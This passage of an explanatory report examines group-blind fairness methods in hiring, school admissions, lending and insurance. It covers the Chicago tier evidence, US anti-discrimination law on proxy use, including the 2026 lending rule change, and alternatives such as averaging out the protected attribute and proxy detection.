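| Payton: score alone | 21% | 99.1 | 97.1 | 0.4 |
| Payton: race and income bonuses | 37% | 98.8 | 94.6 | 1.8 |
| Payton: neighbourhood tiers | 37% | 98.0 | 89.0 | 3.2 |
| Northside: score alone | 19% | 99.0 | 97.0 | 0.2 |
| Northside: race and income bonuses | 36% | 98.7 | 94.2 | 1.8 |
| Northside: neighbourhood tiers | 36% | 97.7 | 87.3 | 3.8 |

The last column compares white and Asian students with Black and Hispanic students at the same school.

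For the same diversity, the tiers lower the mean score about four times as much as the bonuses do. Even one point matters at this level. Students with a composite score of 99 average about 11 on a measure of success in college-level exams taken at school, while those with 98 average about 8. The tiers also widen the gap between the groups within each school, as Ray and Sethi's theory predicts for blind selection.

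Within minority groups, the tiers move places from high scorers in better-off neighbourhoods to lower scorers in poor ones. With the bonuses, every low-income Black or Hispanic applicant to Northside with a score of at least 94.2 would have got in. Under the tiers, an applicant scoring 87 had a chance, while fewer than half of those scoring between 90 and 95 got in. The pattern at Payton was similar. Almost all the applicants who lost places, whatever their race, came from tracts above the median for income and education.

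The tiers helped some applicants who did not add to diversity. White and Asian applicants who were not poor could get in with a score of 94 under the tiers, but would have needed more than 98.5 under the bonuses. Ellison and Pathak also simulated the old quotas. Compared with those, the tiers cut the Black share at Payton from 28% to 15% without raising the mean score.

Part of the loss comes from Chicago's crude design, which reduces six characteristics to four tiers. To estimate how much, Ellison and Pathak used machine learning to predict which high-scoring applicants were Black or Hispanic. The method chose predictors from Chicago's six characteristics and 145 others from the census, and one version also used each applicant's family income. They then ranked applicants by composite score plus a multiple of the predicted probability. This ranking has the same form as the best group-blind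 rule and is the closest the Chicago evidence comes to a DLP.

The version with family income raised the mean score from 98.0 to 98.5 at Payton and from 97.7 to 98.0 at Northside, with the same minority share. Better design therefore recovered more than half of the avoidable loss at Payton but less than a third at Northside. The Northside figure slightly understates the gain from better design, because the new rule also admitted more low-income students. Most of the remaining loss probably comes from not using race. Long (2015), in *Is There a “Workable” Race‐Neutral Alternative to Affirmative Action in College Admissions?*, likewise found that selecting on predicted minority status can produce a class with lower predicted grades and graduation rates than selecting on actual status.

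Census data predict race poorly among these applicants because the schools take only the best. A student from a poor tract who scores 99 is unusual for that tract and may differ from the neighbours in other ways too. A proxy that works well across a city can be weak among applicants near the cutoff.

### Selective colleges since the 2023 ruling

Many more colleges have faced this problem since the US Supreme Court ruled against race-based admissions in 2023. In *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit*, Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria (2025) estimated the size of the gap these colleges would have to close. They fitted a model to the self-reported results of nearly 550,000 people who applied between 2012 and 2020, then simulated treating every applicant as white.

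In the simulation, the number of Black students admitted to the 34 most selective colleges fell by 38% and the number of Hispanic students by 27%, while the average SAT score rose by no more than 10 points. Little changed at the less selective colleges that enrol over three quarters of students. The simulation keeps every other weight unchanged, so it measures the effect of ignoring race when colleges do nothing else to restore diversity. It may overstate the role of race, because the model can't separate a preference based on race from one based on unrecorded features that correlate with race, such as family income.

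Letting applicants withhold their test scores is one group-blind way to recover some diversity. In the simulation, it reduced the losses to 34% for Black students and 21% for Hispanic students, but it also eliminated the gain in SAT scores. Another way is to favour poorer applicants. Sirolly and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining diversity at 153 selective colleges by favouring recipients of federal grants for low-income students would require $8 billion more in financial aid each year, an increase of 80%.

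### When a proxy measures real disadvantage

All these estimates count a place given to a lower scorer from a poor neighbourhood as a loss, except where it adds to diversity. Many people would disagree. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that socioeconomic preferences help applicants who face real obstacles, whereas the beneficiaries of racial preferences are often quite privileged in other ways. Bleemer's *The impact of Proposition 209 and access-oriented UC admissions policies* reports that many universities favour disadvantaged applicants to promote social mobility and make up for unequal schooling.

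If that is the aim, a Black student from a comfortable district who loses a place to a lower-scoring Black student from a poor one has not necessarily suffered an injustice. Unlike hair length, poverty may itself be a reason to favour an applicant. One way to tell the two kinds of proxy apart is to ask whether the institution would still favour the feature if it were not correlated with race.

A different argument is that a good score achieved in difficult circumstances is a sign of greater ability. If so, information about disadvantage would help predict success and would belong in η(x). Data from the seven colleges offer little support for this. Among students with the same scores and grades, those from districts with more Black residents tended to finish lower in their class, perhaps because their schools had prepared them less well. But class rank is a narrow measure of success, and the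 disadvantage may have continued at college.

Chicago's tiers worked poorly even as a way to admit low-income students. At Payton, they raised the share of students eligible for subsidised school lunches from 15% to 25%. Giving extra points directly to eligible applicants would have achieved the same increase with a much smaller spread of scores. For any given spread of scores, a preference based only on race would also have admitted more low-income students than the tiers did. High scorers from poor tracts are often not poor themselves, and among high scorers, race predicts poverty better than neighbourhood does.

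Ellison and Pathak point out that disadvantage is more than low income. It can include violence at home or nearby, a lack of books, and teachers with low expectations, and the city does not record any of these for each student. A neighbourhood tier might capture some of them, so the evidence that tiers are a poor measure of family income is stronger than the evidence that they are a poor measure of disadvantage in general.

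The argument from disadvantage is weaker still when an algorithm sets the weights to meet a racial target, because it rewards a feature for predicting race, whether or not the feature reflects hardship. Fryer and colleagues' rules gave large bonuses to districts with many Black residents. These districts may often have been poor, but the blind rule did not favour low district income itself more than the prediction of class rank had at any of the seven colleges. At four, it shifted the weight towards richer districts.

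## Does hiding the attribute satisfy anti-discrimination law?

In the United States, using a model can be illegal even if race and sex are not among its inputs. Intentional discrimination includes the deliberate use of proxies, and a DLP gives weight to proxies because they indicate group membership. Legal scholars disagree about whether that makes a DLP unlawful. The rulings they cite concern older practices, such as employment tests. Federal agencies have been much stricter about proxies since 2025.

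### Legal doctrines and technical parities

*Disparate treatment* is intentional discrimination. It covers decisions based openly on a protected characteristic and, as Lipton and colleagues note, the intentional use of proxies, such as literacy tests for voters. Treatment parity concerns only the model's inputs. An employer who rejected everyone with long hair to avoid hiring women would satisfy treatment parity but still commit disparate treatment.

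*Disparate impact* arises when a practice that looks neutral harms one group disproportionately and without good reason. It doesn't require proof of intent, but unequal rates alone don't establish it. In lending, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a practice was lawful if it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less discriminatory way. Impact parity has no such exception, so a model can fail an 80% rule and still be lawful.

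Disparate-impact claims are available only under some statutes. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a lending rule from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, reviews the Supreme Court's decisions on these claims. The Court allowed them for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) and for housing in 2015. In 2005, a plurality of the justices accepted them for age discrimination at work. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main statute on discrimination in lending, allows them.

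An employer with unequal hiring rates thus has a reason to narrow the gap, but the ban on disparate treatment limits how it can do so.

### Why a DLP looks safer than separate thresholds

The most accurate way to reach a given level of parity is to set a separate cutoff for each group, but a 1991 amendment to Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, forbids this for employment tests. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2011) makes it unlawful, with no exception for good intentions, to adjust scores, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Cutoffs of 0.38 for women and 0.62 for men would break this rule if a model that scores applications counts as a test.

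Lenders face a similar barrier. Under the CFPB's official commentary, a statistical credit-scoring system may use age as a variable in some circumstances, but no other protected characteristic.

A DLP applies one formula and one cutoff to everybody, and it never reads a new applicant's sex. Its defenders can also appeal to *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about an employment test. The Court wrote that employers cannot take adverse action "because of an individual's race", a passage quoted in the Department of Justice's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025). Lipton and colleagues, citing the legal scholar Pauline Kim, still consider DLPs well aligned with the ruling because they are a way to design a fair test in advance. On this reading, an employer may not change candidates' results because of their race, but may consider race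 when deciding what a future test will measure.

The text of Title VII is consistent with this reading but does not settle the question. Justia's summary of *Griggs* describes a section that permits professionally developed ability tests, as long as they are not "designed, intended, or used to discriminate". An employer can therefore consider a test's effects when designing it. But a man rejected by a DLP could argue that a test built to lower men's pass rate was designed to discriminate.

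If the defenders are right, the proof that thresholds are more accurate matters much less in practice. A NeurIPS referee of the 2018 paper by Lipton and colleagues pointed out that DLPs could be in some sense Pareto-optimal where they are lawful and thresholds are not, meaning that no other lawful rule would offer more parity without losing accuracy. The referee added that if the law never allows DLPs while forbidding thresholds, it hardly matters how far DLPs fall short. The argument also requires a better DLP than the one Lipton and colleagues tested on credit data.

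This question is unusually pressing under American law. Lohaus and colleagues note that the European Union gives organisations more freedom to correct indirect discrimination, the EU counterpart of disparate impact, so an employer there may have less reason to hide the attribute.

### Is a DLP disparate treatment?

Lipton and colleagues base their argument on the case where the other features fully encode the protected attribute, so a DLP can reproduce any group-aware rule. They think the reproduced rule should be "no less legally suspect" than the original. Otherwise, an employer who wanted to discriminate could escape the law by rewriting the rule to use proxies instead of the attribute.

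Lohaus and colleagues extend the argument to models that infer the attribute imperfectly. They first argue that it makes no difference whether a decision-maker is told someone's race or infers it, citing *Hunt v. Cromartie*, a 1999 Supreme Court case about whether location had served as a proxy for race. They add that anyone who denies that a model can commit disparate treatment using photographs would also have to deny that people can discriminate by appearance.

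Lohaus and colleagues then consider how plaintiffs prove intent when the decision-maker won't admit it. In *Troupe v. May Department Stores* (1994), a federal appeals court accepted evidence, even if not rigorously statistical, that an employer systematically treated "similarly situated" people better when they lacked the protected characteristic. Lohaus and colleagues treat two people as similarly situated if they get the same score from a model trained without a parity requirement. Their two-headed network adjusts that score for apparent sex, so it treats similarly situated people differently by design. In some of their experiments, ordinary fairness-trained networks made nearly the same decisions as the two-headed network, so the researchers conclude that the same evidence would count against ordinary networks too.

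The argument is weakest where it assumes that people with equal scores are in similar situations. If the labels came from managers who favoured men, a woman and a man with the same score may not be equally good candidates, and the employer could say that the adjustment corrects for their bias. Lohaus and colleagues accept this defence when the labels do not measure performance directly and are known to be biased. They trace it to Michael Selmi, who argued that the defendants in *Ricci* could have done better by challenging how well their test predicted performance. But an employer using this defence would have to argue that its own past decisions were discriminatory.

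Joshua Kroll and colleagues took the opposite view in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). Lohaus and colleagues quote them as calling non-discrimination built into an algorithm's initial design "the safest path that decision makers can take", and report that they thought it less likely to count as disparate treatment than altering scores afterwards. Lohaus and colleagues object that this argument relies on nobody knowing how the finished system works. The objection is even stronger for the linear model of Zafar and colleagues, because anyone with access to the weights can see that long hair raises an applicant's score.

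Jason Bent, another legal scholar, argued in 2019 that DLPs show an intent to treat races differently because they combine racial data with a fairness constraint, even if only in training. He also proposed training the model with and without the constraint and treating every changed decision as evidence of different treatment. Lohaus and colleagues reply that retraining a neural network changes many decisions anyway, so evidence has to come from a systematic pattern across many people.

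That reply does not help the employer who uses logistic regression. Training Zafar and colleagues' model is a convex problem, so the same data and settings give essentially the same decisions each time. In the admissions experiment, Bent's test would identify all 43 people the model rejected because of the constraint. The employer could still dispute the comparison, because it might have trained many different unconstrained models, and each would give a different list of people.

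Some uses of protected data look easier to defend. Kroll and colleagues observed that the Court in *Ricci* showed no concern about using race to check that a test worked equally well for every racial group. Lohaus and colleagues infer that constraints on a model's errors may be lawful more often than constraints on its acceptance rates. They also point to Kim's later work on methods that don't define fairness by outcomes. Deborah Hellman argues that even using the attribute at decision time can sometimes be acceptable, because disparate treatment depends on intent.

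Lohaus and colleagues take a position between Kroll and Bent. They think the answer depends on the model and its data, and that the risk is greatest when the original gap is large and the parity requirement is strict. Their argument is strongest when a model infers the attribute well, and much weaker when it relies on weak proxies, as in the admissions experiment. If courts adopted this reasoning, models with weak proxies would be the most likely to survive a legal challenge, even though they are among those that do the most damage within groups. Bent's argument from intent would not favor these models, because it applies however weak the proxies are.

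### Could the rejected woman sue?

Consider one of the short-haired women in the simulated hiring data whom the DLP rejected despite 12 years' experience.

She would struggle to show that the employer treated her worse than a man, because a man with the same experience and hair gets the same score and is also rejected. If she argues that hair is irrelevant and compares herself with all men who have 12 years' experience, her case is weaker, because those men have shorter hair on average and so tend to score lower than women with that experience. A disparate-impact claim on behalf of women would also fail, since the DLP raised women's hiring rate.

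Her better argument would be that sex motivated the scoring formula, even though the employer never looked at hers, because the DLP gave weight to hair length only because it correlates with sex. Under the U.S. Code, an employer breaks the law when the complaining party shows that sex "was a motivating factor" in an employment practice, and the provision does not specify whose sex. The employer would answer that it rejected her for having short hair, and that the formula took account of the sex of past applicants rather than hers. The passage from *Ricci* about an individual's race supports the employer, and none of the rulings that Lipton and colleagues or Lohaus and colleagues cite resolves the point.

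Her legal case is stronger if the model infers sex explicitly. Suppose a two-headed network mistakes a woman for a man, and the employer rejects her under the men's cutoff although her score was above the women's cutoff. If using different cutoffs is itself unlawful, as Lohaus and colleagues believe, the employer can hardly defend the rejection by saying that the network mistook her sex.

The admissions experiment suggests another possible claim, based on national origin. Applicants' countries of origin helped to predict their sex, because some countries sent a higher proportion of men than others. A DLP could therefore lower the score of a woman from a country whose applicants are mostly men. American law protects national origin separately, so she might have a claim on that ground even if she had none for sex discrimination. Lipton and colleagues do not report the weights, so nobody can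 tell whether this happened to any of the five women.

In every version, she would first have to discover how the employer trained the model, because her rejection letter wouldn't mention hair and a list of the model's inputs wouldn't include sex.

### Race-neutral admissions after the 2023 ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that universities could no longer justify racial preferences by the value of a diverse student body. Racial classifications must pass *strict scrutiny*, which requires a compelling interest and a policy narrowly tailored to it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that universities could still consider what applicants say about how race has affected their lives. He also warned them not to use "application essays or other means" to restore the system the Court had ruled unlawful.

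The ruling left open whether a college may choose race-neutral criteria to admit a more diverse class. *Race-Neutrality, Baselines, and Ideological Jujitsu After Students for Fair Admissions*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, sets out the case against allowing this. Under *Washington v. Davis*, a neutral criterion counts as a racial classification if an institution adopts it to disadvantage a racial minority and it has that effect. Racial classifications face strict scrutiny whether they help or hurt minorities, so it seems that a neutral criterion adopted to help a minority does too.

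The Supreme Court has neither accepted nor rejected this reasoning. One reply is that the justices in *Davis* wrote repeatedly of "invidious" discrimination, which suggests a purpose to harm. Another is that conservatives long recommended admitting the top students from every high school as a race-neutral alternative, even though such plans were meant to admit more minority students. The legal scholar Sonja Starr argues that the Court's earlier cases forbid using race as a means but permit race-conscious goals.

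A DLP fits awkwardly into Starr's distinction. Its finished rule is neutral in form, like a college's guarantee of places by class rank. But a college can set that guarantee without processing data on anyone's race, whereas training a DLP uses the recorded race of each past applicant to set the weights. An opponent could therefore say that race is part of the means as well as the end.

Whether a policy disadvantages a group also depends on the baseline. The *Texas Law Review* article considers a college that replaces selection by grades and test scores with a lottery among everyone above a minimum standard. White and Asian American applicants receive a smaller share of places than under the previous policy, but no smaller than their share of the pool. A federal appeals court has found no precedent for using a group's success under the previous policy as the proper baseline. If the baseline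 is the applicant pool instead, exact demographic parity disadvantages no group. This defence would help a college against a claim about groups, but not against an individual who can show that they lost a place because of a racially motivated formula.

### Federal policy on proxies since 2025

An April 2025 executive order, quoted by the CFPB, made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order cannot overturn the Supreme Court rulings that recognize this liability in employment and housing.

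The Justice Department's guidance followed in July. It applies to organisations that receive federal funds and is also addressed to other employers. The department considers neutral criteria legally problematic if an organisation intentionally uses them as substitutes for race or sex and selects them because they "correlate with" a protected characteristic, or if it adopts them to advantage or disadvantage people by group. One example is recruiting in areas chosen mainly for their racial make-up. The department also advises against favouring first-generation students to admit more people of one race, and warns that any "intent to influence demographic representation" risks breaking the law.

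A DLP trained for impact parity comes close to this description. Its user wants to change how many people from each group the model accepts, and the training procedure chooses weights according to how features correlate with group membership. Choosing a procedure that rewards such correlations is a deliberate act, even if nobody selected hair length by hand.

The law firm Debevoise's *Key Takeaways* (2025) describes the memo as a non-binding statement of the administration's views, so courts may disagree with it. The department also advises organisations to check whether their neutral criteria act as proxies, which is difficult without data on race or sex. An organisation could therefore follow the guidance by using this data to find and remove proxies, but using it to achieve parity would put the organisation at legal risk.

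### The change in lending rules

For nearly 50 years, the federal regulation on credit discrimination included an "effects test", under which lenders could be liable for disparate impact. The CFPB removed the test in April 2026, and the change took effect on 21 July 2026 (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no wording about effects. Opponents cite congressional reports from the 1970s that refer to *Griggs*, and a federal appeals court that allowed disparate-impact claims.

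Neutral criteria remain unlawful if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected characteristic. This matters for DLPs because "advantaging" covers a lender that adjusts its model to approve more women. The rule therefore removes one of a lender's main reasons for training a DLP but keeps the main legal objection to it. It also bars for-profit lenders from a more open alternative, using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special credit programmes.

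Training the model may raise a separate problem. According to the CFPB's commentary, a lender may use some information about applicants only to test itself for discrimination, and must not consider it when evaluating creditworthiness. A lender that used this information to set a scoring model's weights would have to argue that fitting the model is not part of evaluating creditworthiness.

During the consultation, supporters of the change argued that the effects test pushed lenders to consider race and sex when writing their policies. Opponents replied that the CFPB had given no example of this, and that disparate-impact claims are particularly important for automated credit models, where intent is hard to prove. Some added that borrowers, unlike job applicants, do not compete for a limited number of places. If so, a lender could narrow a gap by approving more people without rejecting anyone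 it would have approved before, though an ordinary DLP does not guarantee that.

Several civil rights and community groups are challenging the new rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360 calls this the second such suit (*CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

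Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act still covers many home loans and that state laws are unchanged. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule, and in September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down. According to Romero's *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026), the association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. A DLP would let a lender avoid this conflict only if a court accepted that using race to train a model is not a race-conscious choice.

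## Which alternatives avoid the harm, and what do they give up?

An employer that stops aiming for equal hiring rates can still use sex in training without favouring applicants who resemble women. It can train a model with sex as an input, then score each applicant by averaging the model's predictions for a man and a woman with that applicant's other features. An employer that insists on equal rates has to use each applicant's sex, create extra places, or accept that some well-qualified people will lose out to less qualified members of their own group.

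### Averaging the attribute out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed this method for models that set prices or decide eligibility. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, developed essentially the same procedure for insurers and gave it a mathematical justification. The score is

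f(x) = Σ_z P(z) · E[Y | x, z],

where P(z) is each group's share of the population. Deleting the attribute also produces an average, but with different weights:

E[Y | x] = Σ_z P(z | x) · E[Y | x, z].

With deletion, a long-haired applicant's score shifts towards the prediction for women, because most long-haired people are women. Averaging combines the predictions for men and women using the same weights for every applicant, so hair can't affect the score as a proxy for sex.

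Suppose half the applicants are women, and 80% of women and 20% of men have long hair. Men have eight years' experience on average and women have six, with a standard deviation of 1.6 years in each group. Within each group, hair and experience are unrelated. Past managers' ratings followed, on average,

rating = 10 + 2 × years − 4 × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man).

Averaging replaces the four-point deduction for women with a two-point deduction for everyone, so the score is 8 + 2 × years. The table compares this with three other linear models. The last column shows how much each model's mean squared error exceeds that of the model that uses sex.

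| Model | Points per year of experience | Points for long hair | Men's lead in average score | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex used as an input | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Sex deleted | 2.4 | −1.92 | 5.95 | 2.0 |
| Sex averaged out | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| DLP that equalises average scores | 1.18 | 3.93 | 0 | 20.2 |

Deletion and the parity-seeking disparate learning process (DLP) both change how women rank against each other, but in opposite directions. After deletion, long hair lowers an applicant's score by nearly two points, because the model's weight on hair length reproduces part of the managers' deduction for women. Under the DLP, long hair raises the score by as much as 3.3 years of experience would, so a short-haired woman with eight years ranks below a long-haired woman with five. Under averaging, women rank by experience alone, as they did in the managers' ratings.

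Men still lead by four points after averaging because they have more experience, so a single cutoff would accept more men than women. If the managers' deduction was prejudice, averaging removes it from the ranking. But averaging would not remove prejudice against a feature such as a career break, because the fitted model would treat the prejudice as a real effect of the break.

Averaging adds twice as much error as deletion, which recovers part of the deduction through hair and experience. Equalising the average scores adds far more error, but most of that increase comes from requiring parity, since even a rule that used sex openly would add 16.

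Averaging also meets the formal definition of a DLP, since it uses sex in training and outputs a function of x alone. Lipton and colleagues' objection about irrelevant proxies therefore applies to DLPs that pursue impact parity, not to every use of the attribute in training. Their accuracy theorem still holds for averaging, so group-specific thresholds with the same acceptance rates would be at least as accurate.

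### When averaging keeps people in order

Averaging preserves the order of two people in a group if the fitted model ranks their features the same way for men and for women. If the rankings conflict, any group-blind rule must either reverse the order in one group or give both sets of features the same score.

In the earlier example of two work histories, men had a 0.7 chance of success with history X and 0.8 with history Y, and women had 0.2 and 0.3. Deletion ranked X first, even though Y was better for both groups. Averaging scores X at 0.45 and Y at 0.55, which is the right order for both men and women.

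With 100 places, the employer would then accept everyone with history Y (20 men and 80 women) instead of 80 men and 20 women. The acceptance gap stays at 60 points but now favours women. The expected number of successes falls from 60 to 40, below the parity rule's 50.

### Insurance pricing

European law forbids insurers to use sex in pricing. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of an invented health insurance portfolio in which women claim more often than men and 85% of smokers are women. An insurer that ignores sex would estimate 0.229 claims per smoker and 0.176 per non-smoker. Part of that difference is due to sex rather than smoking, and averaging over sex changes the estimates to 0.200 and 0.184.

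Women make up 44.8% of this portfolio. They would pay 53.6% of the total cost if the insurer priced on sex, 47.8% if it dropped sex from the model, and 45.7% if it averaged over sex. The last figure is still above their 44.8% share because more of them smoke. The averaged prices would cover only 110.8 of the 112 observed claims, which the insurer can correct by giving women a weight of 48.3% in the average.

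In another example from Lindholm and colleagues, women aged 20 to 40 have birth-related costs, which averaging spreads over everyone of that age. By their formulas, a non-smoking man of 40 has expected costs of 0.163 and pays 0.228, while a non-smoking man of 50 has higher expected costs, 0.171, but pays only 0.186. The older man pays less because women's costs fall between these ages while men's rise, and no price that ignores sex could follow both patterns.

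Under the definition in *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024), a pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if the price for given features stays the same when only the link between those features and the protected attribute changes. The paper proves that avoiding proxy discrimination neither guarantees demographic parity nor follows from it.

In one simulation, men were older than women on average, and the mean squared error was 100 when the model used sex, 197 when sex was deleted and 218 when sex was averaged out. In each case, 100 of the error was random variation that no model could predict. When age and sex were strongly correlated, the difference between men's and women's average prices was largest when sex was averaged out.

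Evidence from New York City pretrial data suggests that averaging-type corrections can also narrow group gaps. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) tested two methods for removing both the direct effect of race and its effect through proxies. Both methods led to substantially fewer detentions of Black defendants than commonly used algorithms, which leave race out. They argue that their methods respect the constitutional principle of equal protection because the methods do not treat people differently based on race.

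### Strong proxies and missing data

Averaging has more difficulty with strong proxies, unlike a parity-seeking DLP, which has the most trouble with weak ones. If some applicants attended a girls' college, for example, scoring them by averaging requires a prediction for men who went there, and no such men exist. Lindholm and colleagues suggest dropping the feature or assuming that sex has the same effect whatever college people attended, although nobody could check that assumption.

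The problem arises even when the proxy encodes the protected attribute only partly. In the ratings example, when hair matches sex 80% of the time, the standard error of hair's weight is 1.25 times what it would be if the two were unrelated. At 98%, it is 3.6 times as large. With limited data, hair could then get a sizeable weight by accident, even though it is irrelevant.

Using consumer data to target food-safety inspections can disproportionately harm Asian establishments. In *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, Altenburger and Ho examined Pope and Sydnor's method for correcting this. They found that it may work poorly when groups have very different features, because the model has to extrapolate, and that common machine-learning techniques made this problem worse.

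Averaging needs the protected attribute in the training data, but not for new applicants. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) reduces this requirement with a network that takes only x as input and outputs a separate prediction for each group. The network also learns to predict the attribute where it is missing. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when records were complete, and much more accurate when many records lacked the attribute. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) extends the approach to insurers that have only privatised versions of the attribute.

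### Separate models for each group

An employer could score men with the men's model and women with the women's model, instead of averaging the two predictions. With the same cutoff for everyone, this is the most accurate option if both models are well fitted. It keeps the order of applicants within each group, and it doesn't matter how well other features encode sex. But the employer has to know each applicant's sex, and the method doesn't aim at parity. In the ratings example, men would lead by eight points on average, twice as much as under averaging. Group-specific thresholds could close the gap afterwards.

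Separate models need enough data for each group. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) point out in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* that this is unrealistic when groups are defined by combinations of sex, race and age, because each model would be trained on few people and could easily overfit.

They use two conditions from earlier work by Ustun, Liu and Parkes. Each group's model must make no more errors on that group than a single pooled model would, and no more than another group's model would. The second condition is called envy-freeness. Divol and Gaucher use the same name for a different condition, which compares individuals within a group.

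Both of Cai and colleagues' conditions concern averages. If a pooled model misclassifies 20 of 100 women and a separate model for women misclassifies 15, the conditions can hold even if the separate model corrects ten of the mistakes but misclassifies five women whom the pooled model classified correctly. Some applicants would also prefer a less accurate model, because it mistakenly accepts them when the more accurate one correctly rejects them.

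Cai and colleagues use no demographic data. Their algorithm learns to group people by their features and trains a model for each group at the same time. They report that this can outperform methods that have the demographic data. However, the no-harm conditions apply to the learned groups, which need not match protected ones. The algorithm may assign two women to different models, so it doesn't guarantee that the order among women is preserved or that women as a group are no worse off. Cai and colleagues also classify two earlier methods that pursue parity without demographic data as violating the no-harm condition.

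### Finding proxies and weakening them

An employer could try to remove proxies from the data. In the ratings example, dropping hair after deleting sex raises the weight on experience from 2.4 to 2.56, because experience then accounts for more of the deduction for women. Dropping every feature that correlates with sex would remove experience too, so everyone would get the same prediction. The added error would be 26.2, compared with 4 under averaging. Using data from a programme that profiles unemployed workers, Pope and Sydnor likewise argue that their method preserves accuracy better than excluding contentious variables.

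Sharma's 2026 framework for lenders tries to find the worst proxies and weaken them without removing them. To score a numeric feature, a lender can divide its values into ranges, such as ten groups of equal size, and calculate what share of people in each range belong to the protected group. The highest share is the feature's score. The lender flags the feature if the score reaches

T = Bπ/(1 − π + Bπ),

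where π is the group's share of the population. The user chooses B, which says how many times more common a range must be among group members than among others. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 83% for one that makes up a fifth.

Looking for the highest share can reveal proxies that averages over the whole population miss. In one of Sharma's simulations, group members were concentrated in a narrow range of a feature. The feature's AUC for predicting the group was 0.52, close to random guessing, but its score on this test was 0.91. On US census records, the test flagged "husband" and "wife".

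Weaker proxies can pass the test. In the hair-length example with an 80% match, long hair is four times as common in one group as in the other, so the test would flag hair length at B = 3 but not at B = 19. At a 60% match, hair length would pass at either setting, although a DLP trained for parity would do more harm within the group than at 80%.

The test also considers one feature at a time, so it misses features that reveal the group only in combination. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, instead looks for parts of a fitted linear model that correlate closely with the attribute. It builds on work by Datta and colleagues on classifiers.

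Lenders often have to estimate race from names and addresses, and errors in the estimate can hide a proxy. Suppose the estimate is 0.9 for every true member of a group and 0.1 for everyone else. If 95% of the people in some range of a feature's values are members, the estimate puts the share at only 86%. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate, but this correction fails if the feature being tested, such as a postcode, was also used to estimate race.

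Once the test flags a feature, a second model uses the person's other features to calculate a correction and adds it to the flagged one. The second model is trained to lower the proxy score without changing the feature more than necessary. Sharma tried this on Californian census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000. Education was a proxy for being recorded as "some other race", a group that made up about 29% of people with the least schooling but 12% of the population.

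Removing education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. At a medium setting, the correction reduced the highest share from 29% to 16% and avoided about three quarters of the accuracy loss from removing education. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

The correction can itself treat members of a group differently. Two women with the same education may get different adjusted values because the rest of their applications differ. Sharma does not report how this changes the ranking within groups. The framework also doesn't aim at parity. An employer that still demanded parity could worsen the harm by removing a proxy, as the hair-length example showed.

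Adjusting a model's inputs does not have to reduce its accuracy. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) measure how inputs differ between groups among people with the same true outcome, and remove those differences. They report that this also made predictions more accurate in New York bail data, where the outcome is known only for some defendants.

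Legal scholars have proposed rules along both lines. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could gradually cap how strongly a variable may act as a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) propose, among other things, requiring the use of models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables, which is close to what averaging does.

### Forbidding harm within a group

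An employer could still aim for parity but forbid the model from taking places from qualified members of the disadvantaged group. This is easy with group-specific thresholds, but an employer whose model doesn't see group membership usually needs more places to do it.

In the hair-length example, B includes both long-haired and short-haired people, so the employer can protect every member of B who scored 0.6 only by accepting everyone who scored 0.6. That fills all 100 places and leaves the 20-point gap unchanged.

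With 28 extra places, the blind employer could also accept half of the long-haired applicants who scored 0.4, giving each group 64 places on average. An employer that knew everyone's group would need only 20 extra places. If hair matched the group for 60% of people, the blind employer would need 52, and with no proxy it would need 100 and have to accept everyone. Nobody loses a place in any of these cases, but hair still affects who gets the extra ones.

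Constraints applied during training offer weaker protection. Zafar and colleagues' method has a version that protects chosen individuals, but it covers only people in the training data, not new applicants. Constraining the order within groups, as Kim and colleagues do, can reduce reversals, but it usually sacrifices some parity when the number of places is fixed and the proxies only partly encode the protected attribute.

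### Lotteries near the cutoff

A lottery among applicants near the cutoff avoids giving weight to hair. It makes most sense when their scores are too close to distinguish them reliably, because choosing at random then loses little accuracy. Like the monotone lotteries in college admissions, it can give higher-scoring applicants in each group at least as good a chance as lower-scoring ones, but a lower-scoring applicant may still be selected over a higher-scoring one.

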